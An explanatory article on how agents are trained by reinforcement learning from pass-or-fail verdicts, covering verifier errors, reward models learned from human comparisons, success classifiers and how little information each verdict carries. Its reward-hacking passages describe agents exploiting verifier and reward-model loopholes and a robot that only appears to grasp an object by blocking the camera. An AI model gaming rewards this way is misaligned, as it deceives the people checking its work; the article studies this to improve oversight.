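# Human verification of task completion in agent training, and how much feedback a capability gain needs

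## How an agent is trained on success and failure, and where the human comes in

Human verification of task completion means having people judge whether an AI agent finished its task, so that training can reward success. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, clicking through websites or moving a robot arm. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a person or a program decides whether it succeeded, and the training software adjusts the agent to make successful behaviour more likely. People can judge almost any task, but they are slow, and a single training run can produce tens of thousands of attempts. Developers therefore ration human judgement and leave most of the grading to software. How much capability an agent gains from a given amount of human judgement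 depends a good deal on what one counts.

### The training loop

Training changes the policy, the neural network that chooses the agent's actions. Given the task and everything that has happened so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. For an agent built on a language model, the actions are pieces of text, some of which run as commands. A complete run at a task is called an attempt, episode, rollout or trajectory. The policy chooses actions with some randomness, so two attempts at the same task usually differ, and one may succeed while the other fails. After each attempt, a verifier (a person, a program or another model) gives a verdict, which the training software converts into a numerical reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. An update then changes the network's weights slightly to make the actions that led to high reward more probable. The updated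 policy makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that learned this way. The developers trained an open language model, Qwen3-32B, on 4,500 problems from real software projects. The agent could run shell commands, search and edit files, and declare itself finished. The project's own tests then ran on the changed code. The reward was 1 if the selected tests all passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise, so no person graded the attempts. In 200 updates, the success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues, rose from 23% to 42%.

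A single reward for a run of up to 100 steps doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones. An agent could reach a correct fix in its first ten steps and then edit unrelated files until time ran out, and a passing test would reinforce those edits along with the fix. The developers therefore ignored attempts that hit a time or length limit, so that they rewarded only work the agent had deliberately submitted.

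### Crediting an attempt against its group

The raw reward is a poor measure of how much to reinforce an attempt, because success on an easy task is expected. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced this network with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to the same question (64 in that work) and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

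The simplest version comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. With *G* attempts at one task and rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, attempt *i* receives the credit

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and two succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The update then makes every action in the two successful attempts somewhat more likely and every action in the six failures somewhat less likely. If seven of the eight succeed, the values are only +0.125 for each success and −0.875 for the one failure.

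When all eight attempts receive the same verdict, every credit is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning cannot improve a policy that cannot succeed even once, because there is no reward signal.

*DeepSeekMath* also divided each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Liu and colleagues removed. The division gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly every attempt gets the same verdict. In a group of eight, it raises the credit for each success from 0.75 to about 1.7 when two attempts succeed, and from 0.875 to about 2.6 when one does. Another common variant compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts. Kevin Murphy's textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this only multiplies the simple credit by *G*/(*G* − 1), or 8/7 for a group of eight.

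Rewards can give partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) rewarded a coding agent with the fraction of requested checks it satisfied, so 3 out of 12 earned 0.25. If the agent broke any test of the software's existing behaviour, the reward fell to zero. A group of attempts at the same task can therefore be ranked even if none of them completes it.

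### Who or what gives the verdict

A person can read the record of an attempt, inspect the result and decide whether the attempt succeeded. A programmatic check is code, such as a test suite or a database query, that returns pass or fail. A reward model is a network trained on human labels to predict how a person would judge the attempt. A model judge is a general-purpose AI model that is given the task and the record of the attempt and asked whether the attempt succeeded.

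Automating the verdict shifts the human work to writing tasks and tests. Experts at the data company Surge AI wrote the 1,700 tasks that Mehta and colleagues used, along with hidden tests for each. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate computers through the screen, points out that hand-written verifiers cover only a small set of curated tasks and cannot grade an old recording whose software environment no longer exists.

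Every verifier makes mistakes, and they come in two directions. A false positive passes a failed attempt; a false negative fails a successful one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the rates as conditional probabilities: the false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong attempt earns a reward, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the chance that a right one does not. A right attempt therefore earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺. The gap between them is

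*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Subtracting the group average cancels whatever right and wrong attempts have in common, so this gap drives learning. On one set of mathematics problems in the survey, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its *J* was about 0.90. A language model checking answers to the same set had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its *J* was about 0.50. If the errors fall at random, the policy should still improve under the weaker verifier, but more slowly. At *J* = 0 the policy drifts, and below zero it gets worse.

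Human verdicts are also inexact. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two people judge each of 106 attempts at web tasks. The annotators disagreed about the outcome of roughly one in five.

### Reward hacking

Verifier errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because the policy can learn to produce the pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the verifier wrongly rewarded a trigger, the word "python". Accuracy at the end of training was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. A similar trigger that was rewarded only half the time did not cause such a drop. Most of the studies in the survey trained models on mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi found none that measured verifier errors in the training of long-running agents, so the numbers may not apply to those agents.

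Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the task's author wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward, the one training uses, is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all possible randomized policies, a pair of reward functions meets that standard only if one of them is constant. This result concerns which policies exist, and a particular training run may never find the bad ones.

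A training run can produce fewer correct answers even as its average reward rises. Suppose a verifier passes 50 of every 100 attempts, and 5 of those passes are mistakes, leaving 45 real successes. After more training it passes 70, of which 35 are mistakes. The average reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.70, while real successes have fallen to 35. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training produces this pattern, assuming the verifier never rejects correct work. The paper also proves that the training record cannot reveal the problem, because the prompts, responses and verifier's labels would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. More grading by the same verifier therefore cannot help, but an audit, which independently labels whether an accepted response was correct, can. In the paper's experiments, a correction based on audits of some responses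 reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. People can supply these audit labels even when software grades every attempt.

### Why people cannot grade everything

A modest training run of 100 updates, each using 64 tasks with 8 attempts per task, produces 100 × 64 × 8 = 51,200 attempts. At five minutes per human verdict, grading them takes about 4,270 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. Hiring more people would get the grading done sooner but wouldn't lower its total cost. Grading also delays training, because the next round of attempts has to come from the updated policy, and the 512 verdicts for each update take about 43 hours of work.

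These sizes are realistic. The table applies the same five minutes to two published runs, both of which in fact used automated tests.

| Run | Tasks × attempts per batch | Batches | Attempts | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 64 × 8 | 100 | 51,200 | 4,270 |
| Together AI | 64 × 8 | 200 | 102,400 | 8,530 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 16 × 8 | 108 | 13,824 | 1,150 |

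Larger groups take even longer to grade. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports software-agent training with 16 tasks and 64 attempts at each, which would require 85 hours of human grading per batch at five minutes per attempt. Five minutes is probably an underestimate, since annotators for *Counsel* (2026) who checked a model judge's criticisms of agent attempts needed about 20 to 30 minutes for each one.

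The problem is older than language-model agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and wanted to cut the required feedback by several orders of magnitude. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of short video clips and used it to score the rest of the agent's behavior. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

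### Four ways to count feedback

A claim that an agent learned from "little feedback" may refer to any of four quantities, and a training run can be low in one and high in another.

*Labelled tasks* come with a reference answer or a check. Mehta and colleagues used 1,700, a small number for a training set, though each one took expert work to write.

A *human verdict* is a single judgement by a person. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons per task. The coding runs in the table used no human verdicts during training.

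*Automatically graded attempts* are runs that software scored. There were 13,824 of these for the 1,700 tasks, about eight per task, and about 23 per task for Together AI's 4,500 tasks. Reusing a task takes computing time but no further human judgement.

The number of verdicts does not determine how many *human hours* the work takes. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons fit into an hour. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours to obtain 1,019 computer-use attempts with reliable verdicts, using three annotators for each attempt and senior reviewers for disputed ones. People can also spend hours supervising without giving any verdicts. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), robots detected their own successes while one operator watched over all three or four robot stations.

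### What counts as a gain

Capability gains are just as hard to compare as amounts of feedback. Researchers report gains as changes in success rate, throughput or benchmark score, and there is no fixed way to convert one measure into another.

*HELP* (2026), a study of robot training, defines success rate as the share of attempts that complete the task and throughput as tasks completed per hour. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time and takes two minutes per attempt would complete 18 tasks an hour. If training raised its success rate to 80% but slowed each attempt to three minutes, it would complete 16. In the study, execution time rose after the first round of training and fell after the second, and most of the improvement in throughput came from the higher success rate.

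The measured gain from the same training can vary widely between benchmarks. The single run by Mehta and colleagues added 4.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software problems, and 20 points on SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours. But SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so the 20-point gain means the agent went from solving one task to solving five. The number of points gained per labelled task therefore differs by a factor of about four depending on the benchmark, even though the training set is the same.

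An agent's score also depends on the scoring rules. Together AI's agent solved 42.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified with one attempt per problem, 59% when other software picked the most promising of 16 attempts, and 71% when a problem counted as solved if any of the 16 was right.

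## Turning a few hundred human judgements into a reward for every attempt

Christiano and colleagues designed their 2017 reward model for behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or specify in code, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. The model also scored behaviour that people never saw, so the result depended on how much it could learn from a few hundred or a few thousand human judgements.

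### The 2017 method

Three processes run side by side. The policy acts in a simulator and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the rewards that a reward model predicts. Software takes pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far. The person therefore keeps judging the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward keeps changing in response to the answers.

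Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. Contractors received brief instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For a hopping robot, that meant the clip in which it moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Contractors who judged Atari video games first played the game for five minutes.

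The researchers chose comparisons because people found it much easier to consistently compare clips than to consistently score them. People needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip length at which judging time grew in proportion to length.

### From a choice to a reward

The reward model assigns a number to every step of an attempt. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the totals of those numbers over the first and second clip. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the totals into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

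*P*(1 beats 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the person's actual answer:

loss = −[*μ*₁ ln *P*(1 beats 2) + *μ*₂ ln *P*(2 beats 1)]

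Here *μ*₁ is 1 and *μ*₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, and the values are reversed if the person chose the second. Both are ½ for a tie. The full loss sums this expression over all comparisons.

Suppose the predicted rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if they prefer the first and 1.31 if they prefer the second. Either way, the update raises the total for the chosen clip and lowers the other. The size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, so it is 0.27 if the person chooses the first clip and 0.73 if they choose the second.

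A single comparison bears only on the two clips' total rewards, so it can't show which of the 25 steps in an Atari clip made it better. The network has to infer that from many comparisons. If people keep preferring clips in which the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, the network can learn to reward the frames showing that event, because the preferred clips have them in common. Once it has learned such patterns, it can score any step, including those in attempts that nobody watched.

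People also press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, a wrong answer about an obvious pair has almost zero probability and therefore a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%. If two totals are 6 apart, a contrary answer pushes them with a strength of nearly 1 under the plain formula but only about 0.04 with the allowance for error, so a single mistake has little effect.

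The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels, and averaged their normalised predictions. The software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winners, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the random behaviour of an untrained policy. The labelling rate then declined, reaching half its starting value after two million steps.

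### What the labels bought

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, which they never saw. With 1,400 synthetic labels, from software that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The suggested reason is that the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the policy gets useful signals earlier.

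Each of the seven Atari games used 5,500 human comparisons. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, it did better than an agent trained on the real score. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the score at first, whereas the labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking. Each of these human-label results comes from a single run, and on two of the robot tasks an author did the labelling.

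Human encouragement of this kind can also backfire. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

The backflip had no benchmark reward to measure against. The agent learned it from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. During that time the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

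In the Atari runs, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips covered 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million on which the agent trained. Christiano and colleagues estimated that such a run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour, for five hours at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost nearly as much as labour. This conclusion depends on each judgement taking only seconds. At five minutes each, 5,000 labels would cost about $3,000 at the same wage.

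### Why labels have to follow the policy

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with parts of the method removed. One version used only labels from the start of training. On *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The early labels captured only part of the true reward. As the policy improved, it reached situations unlike those in the labelled clips, where the reward model's predictions were unreliable.

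More labels do not solve this if they describe another policy's behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs, which had used the full schedule of 6,800 labels, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games (*Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*), the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed, because the new agents had found loopholes in the reward model. When labels keep arriving during training, an annotator can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common, and Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. Most of their annotators were synthetic, so the result shows what timely and accurate labels can do, but not whether tired people would notice the exploits.

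*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a frozen reward model in several small environments and found that it was good enough where it already captured the true reward. Where it did not, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. In practice, it is hard to know which case applies before training ends, and longer training against a fixed reward model makes over-optimisation more likely.

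Fresh labels also fail when the behaviour fools the labeller. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. Adding thick white lines to the image fixed that case by helping people judge depth.

### Labelling success directly

A comparison shows which of two clips is better, but both may be failures. Adding the same amount to *R*₁ and *R*₂ leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, so comparisons alone give the reward no fixed value that means "done". A success classifier, a network trained on pass-or-fail labels, provides one by estimating the probability *p* that a state, often a camera image, shows the completed task.

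Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used such classifiers to train a real robot arm. For a label *y*, equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the usual loss is

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

and the reward for reaching the state is ln *p*. This is closely related to the comparison method. If *R*₂ is fixed at zero, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + 1), the standard way for a classifier to turn a score into a probability. A pass-or-fail label is in effect a comparison with a fixed standard.

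The logarithm can give the robot some guidance before the task is complete. A state with *p* = 0.01 gets a reward of −4.6, one with *p* = 0.5 gets −0.7 and one with *p* = 0.95 gets −0.05, so the reward rises as the scene looks more like success. But this works only if the classifier's output changes gradually, and neural networks tend to switch abruptly between classes. Singh and colleagues smoothed the output by training the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

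The policy can exploit a classifier's mistakes, as it can with any reward model. For each of three tasks, Singh and colleagues supplied 80 images of successful outcomes and compared four ways of training the classifier. The simplest trained it once, before the robot started. The second added human queries. At regular intervals, a person looked at the state the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last query, and said whether the task had succeeded. The third, called VICE, kept retraining the classifier, using every state the robot visited as an example of failure. The fourth combined VICE with the queries. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

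| Classifier training | Push mug onto coaster | Drape cloth over box | Put book on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With human queries | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| With visited states as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The combined method needed 25 queries for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, and between one and a half and four hours of robot time. Ten trials per cell is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of zero against 100% on all three tasks. The method queries states that the classifier rates highly because training steers the policy towards them, and any false positives the policy could exploit are among them. Singh and colleagues first tried querying the states about which the classifier was least certain, but this worked less well.

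To train a success classifier, people judge whether an attempt completed the task, which is a simpler question than which attempt is better and refers to the task itself. Singh and colleagues point out that comparing attempts is especially hard early in training, when all of them may be equally bad. They also used 25 to 75 queries, far fewer than the roughly one thousand in the 2017 work, although their 80 example images are human input too.

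A success-or-failure label doesn't record how close a failed attempt came or how clumsy a successful one was. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) objects that classifiers capture what goal states are but little about how to reach them. *MURAL* (2021) similarly argues that a reward that is zero everywhere except at success doesn't show an exploring agent which unfinished states are worth pursuing. Comparisons can teach these distinctions because people can say which of two failures is better.

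The formula used to turn judgements into rewards matters less than the question annotators are asked. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a fixed underlying value and that annotators' individual biases follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model for language models only needs to rank responses correctly, and that an ordinary binary classifier can learn to do this from preference annotations. Their experiments, which comprised more than 12,000 runs, support the classifier as an alternative. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several responses, but an agent that adds up rewards over many steps may also need the relative size of those rewards to be right, which Christiano and colleagues found mattered on the robot tasks.

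### Getting more out of each label

A better reward model helps little until the policy has learned from it, which takes a lot of experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from fresh experience and then discard it. In PEBBLE, a method from Lee and colleagues, the agent stores its past steps and trains on them repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so the software recalculates all of them after each round of labelling. One new human answer can therefore change the reward for steps the agent took hours earlier.

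PEBBLE also delays the first human comparisons until the agent has explored on its own for 10,000 steps. An untrained robot moves at random, and a choice between two clips of random movement teaches the reward model very little. During exploration, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and a nearby state it has already visited, which encourages it to try unfamiliar movements. The clips then have some variety by the time a person starts comparing them.

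On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward counterpart, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Tests on a four-legged walking task showed that recalculating the stored rewards and the initial exploration both helped PEBBLE. The labels in these experiments were synthetic. In separate tests, Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves and taught the hopping robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. Nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale, so the eighteenfold reduction is only a rough indication.

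A few demonstrations save labels for a similar reason. People can only compare things the agent has already done, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress from comparisons alone on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Having the agent start by imitating recordings of an expert player typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The software also used the recordings to generate labels without asking anyone, by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. This backfires if the expert is mediocre, as on *Breakout*, where the recordings lacked the best strategy.

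### Choosing what to label

There is mixed evidence that asking people about the pairs on which several reward models disagree saves labels. Christiano and colleagues found that it led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement and went back to random choice. Lee and colleagues found a benefit on the four-legged robot and none on two simpler ones. Disagreement shows where the reward model is uncertain, but this may be in situations that a good policy never enters.

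In *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues judge a choice of labels by the policy it produces. They start with a fixed record of an agent's behaviour that contains no rewards. A selection rule picks a limited number of states, and every recorded step from those states receives its true reward. All other rewards are set to zero. A standard algorithm then learns a policy from the record, and the policy's average return is the selection rule's score.

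No simple rule for choosing which states to label worked best in every environment. In a small environment of two rooms joined by a doorway, labelling a random half of the states gave a return of 0.7 out of a possible 1.0, while labelling frequently visited states gave 0.2. The doorway is essential, but the recorded agent seldom passed through it. On a grid with a cliff edge, with 30% of states labelled, random selection did worse, giving an average return of −1,275 compared with −93 for labelling the states that the current policy visits most. A mixed rule, which starts with frequently visited states and shifts towards states that lead to the most promising ones, did well in most environments once many states could be labelled.

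The researchers also looked for the best possible selections. Trying every set of 25 states out of 50 would mean training and testing more than 10¹⁴ policies. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improves the policy most, came close to the best result. But this method is mainly a research tool, because it requires knowing how good each trial policy really is. Choosing 25 of 50 states to label would take 950 such evaluations, each of which is itself a form of feedback.

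The best selections included states along the best route, nearby states from which an agent could recover after a mistake, and traps or other penalties. For task verification, this suggests labelling attempts that nearly succeed and attempts that go badly wrong before labelling more of the typical ones. The evidence is from grids and simplified Atari games, with true rewards in place of human labels. The reduction in labelling was also modest: on one branching task, an agent with labels for half the states got a little over 90% of the best return. Chaudhari and colleagues deliberately used no reward model, so the agent learned nothing about similar states from a label on one state. A few hundred labels are much more useful when a network can generalise from them.

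### What has replaced the 2017 set-up

Developers use the same basic loop to train language models, but people compare whole responses instead of video clips, and the reward model is a language model with a new output layer. Many developers, however, collect the labels once and then train against a fixed reward model, the arrangement that went wrong on *Pong*. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with a method that updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks identified the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the result of training on 200,000 collected in advance.

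Disagreement worked better here than in the Atari experiments. One likely reason is that many of the 16 responses are nearly identical. For a question about the sentiment of a passage, the least informative pair to label was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, and got worse results. A larger language model trained on real human preferences simulated the comparisons, which covered single responses. Asghari and colleagues leave agents to future work. They extrapolated their projected thousandfold saving at a million labels from fitted curves.

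Robotics has largely moved to success classifiers when the task has a clear end. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it succeeds, which labels those images as successes and the rest as failures. For some tasks the researchers added deliberately misleading examples. *PAKT* (2026) trains one classifier per task on top of a ready-made image network and gives a reward of 1 when the predicted probability exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. This reward clearly separates success from failure but lacks the gradual guidance of ln *p*. DeepMind used an approach between the two for agents in a simulated household, with people marking moments of progress.

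General-purpose models have also taken over some of the labelling. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) fine-tuned a single model that handles both images and text to recognise success on six robot tasks, though it used human labels on more than 100,000 recorded attempts. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses such a model to produce cheap preference labels and reserves the expensive labeller for selected pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has a model rank several outcomes at once and trains the reward model on the whole ranking. People were asked to compare pairs partly because longer rankings would try their patience, a limit that doesn't apply to a machine labeller.

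## How much information a pass-or-fail verdict carries

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Most verdicts carry less because the outcome was partly predictable, and the exact limit depends on how often the agent succeeds.

### The limit for one verdict

The information in an event depends on how surprising it is. An event with probability *q* carries −log₂ *q* bits, which is one bit for a probability of ½, two for ¼ and three for ⅛. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, a success carries −log₂ *p* bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − *p*). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, known as the entropy of the verdict:

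*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

When an agent succeeds half the time (*p* = 0.5), the entropy is exactly 1 bit per verdict. At *p* = 0.1, a success carries 3.32 bits and a failure carries 0.15, but successes are rare enough that the average is 0.47. At *p* = 0.01 the average is 0.08, so about twelve verdicts carry as much information as one at *p* = 0.5. The formula is symmetrical, so the average is also 0.08 bits at *p* = 0.99.

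Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows that the same kind of limit applies to how much a model can learn from training. For each attempt, the usual update multiplies a direction by a number. The direction is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more likely, and it depends only on the policy and the attempt. The number, called the credit, is the only part that depends on what the verifier rewards. The update therefore can't contain more information about the goal than the credit does, no matter how long the attempt is or how large the network is.

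This limit applies to policy-gradient methods, which include the group method described earlier. An agent that also learned to predict its environment's responses, such as the error message a command will produce, could learn far more from each attempt.

Grading errors reduce the information further. If half of all attempts are right, a verdict from the rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey carries about 0.75 bits of information about whether the attempt was right, and a verdict from the language model carries about 0.20 bits. It therefore takes nearly four of the language model's verdicts to match one of the checker's, even though the language model's *J*, the gap between the reward rates for right and wrong attempts, is more than half the checker's.

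### When every attempt fails

Group-based training loses some of even this small amount of information, because a group of attempts with identical verdicts produces no update. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *G* is the number of attempts in the group.

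| Success rate | Bits per verdict, at most | Groups of eight with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

At a 1% success rate, 59 of the 64 groups in a typical batch would consist entirely of failures. If people graded the batch at five minutes per attempt, they would spend about 39 of the 43 hours on groups from which the policy learns nothing. A group of eight failures carries about 0.12 bits of information, but subtracting the group average discards it. Larger groups help somewhat, but with 64 attempts per task, 53% of groups would still contain only failures.

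Real training sets contain many tasks that a model always passes or always fails. Koyluoglu had a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before training. On 51.4% of them, it was right either every time or never. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every attempt failed, and found that a larger share was associated with lower model performance. This is only a correlation, and a weaker model would fail on more problems anyway.

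One remedy is to choose tasks whose verdicts are hard to predict. Koyluoglu sorted the problems by how often the untrained model had solved them, then kept updating an estimate of which difficulty levels gave the most varied verdicts. With each method at its best settings, training on problems from those levels raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for problems chosen at random. Generating extra answers and discarding groups whose answers all got the same verdict took about twice as many answers to reach the same accuracy.

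However, the initial sorting took about 304,000 graded answers, while the largest training runs used 32,000. Sorting on that scale is practical when a program checks the answers, but not when people do. Selection rules also can't help with a task the policy never solves.

### The comparison with next-token prediction

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares these figures with the first stage of language-model training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. He estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits at the start of this stage and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict worth less than one bit, and an agent on a long task may write perhaps a million.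 Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The factor measures information relative to computing, so it doesn't translate directly into human effort. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* states that reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, however many tokens the attempt used. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, whether it judges a million-token attempt or a short answer. For a developer with few human verdicts available, the length of an attempt matters mainly because longer attempts take longer to judge, while the success rate determines how much the model can learn from each verdict.

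Generating attempts takes compute, and when the model rarely succeeds, the average verdict also carries less information than the correct answer would. If a question has a one-token answer to which the model gives a probability of 1%, showing it the answer provides 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the average verdict on its own guess. At a probability of 50% the two are equal, and above that the verdict carries more. But a model learning something new starts with a low probability of being right. If it knew nothing and had 100,000 tokens to choose from, it would need about 100,000 guesses, on average, to be right once.

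Most of the training may also happen at low success rates. Scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more computation, suggest that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take four tenfold rises, and each verdict along the way would carry less than half a bit.

Ord adds that these figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less from either kind of training, and that some bits are more useful than others. He suggests that reinforcement learning has still worked so well because it builds great depth in the tasks developers choose, though little breadth. Next-token prediction taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out, and Ord expects training on verdicts to produce less of this unplanned learning.

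Ord's companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more compute when the model is used typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on this scaling is thin. A scaling curve for compute doesn't isolate the effect of information, because longer attempts also take more compute to generate.

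### Why a few bits can be enough

The main reply to this argument is that verdicts carry few bits, but those bits concern whether the task succeeded. Most of the information in a text concerns its exact wording, which has little to do with success. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) develop this point for worked solutions in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. A model that learns by imitating a solution gets no signal about which features made it correct, so it has to learn the phrasing and layout along with the reasoning. When the model instead makes repeated attempts and receives a verdict on each, the features that matter consistently correlate with success, while irrelevant differences average out.

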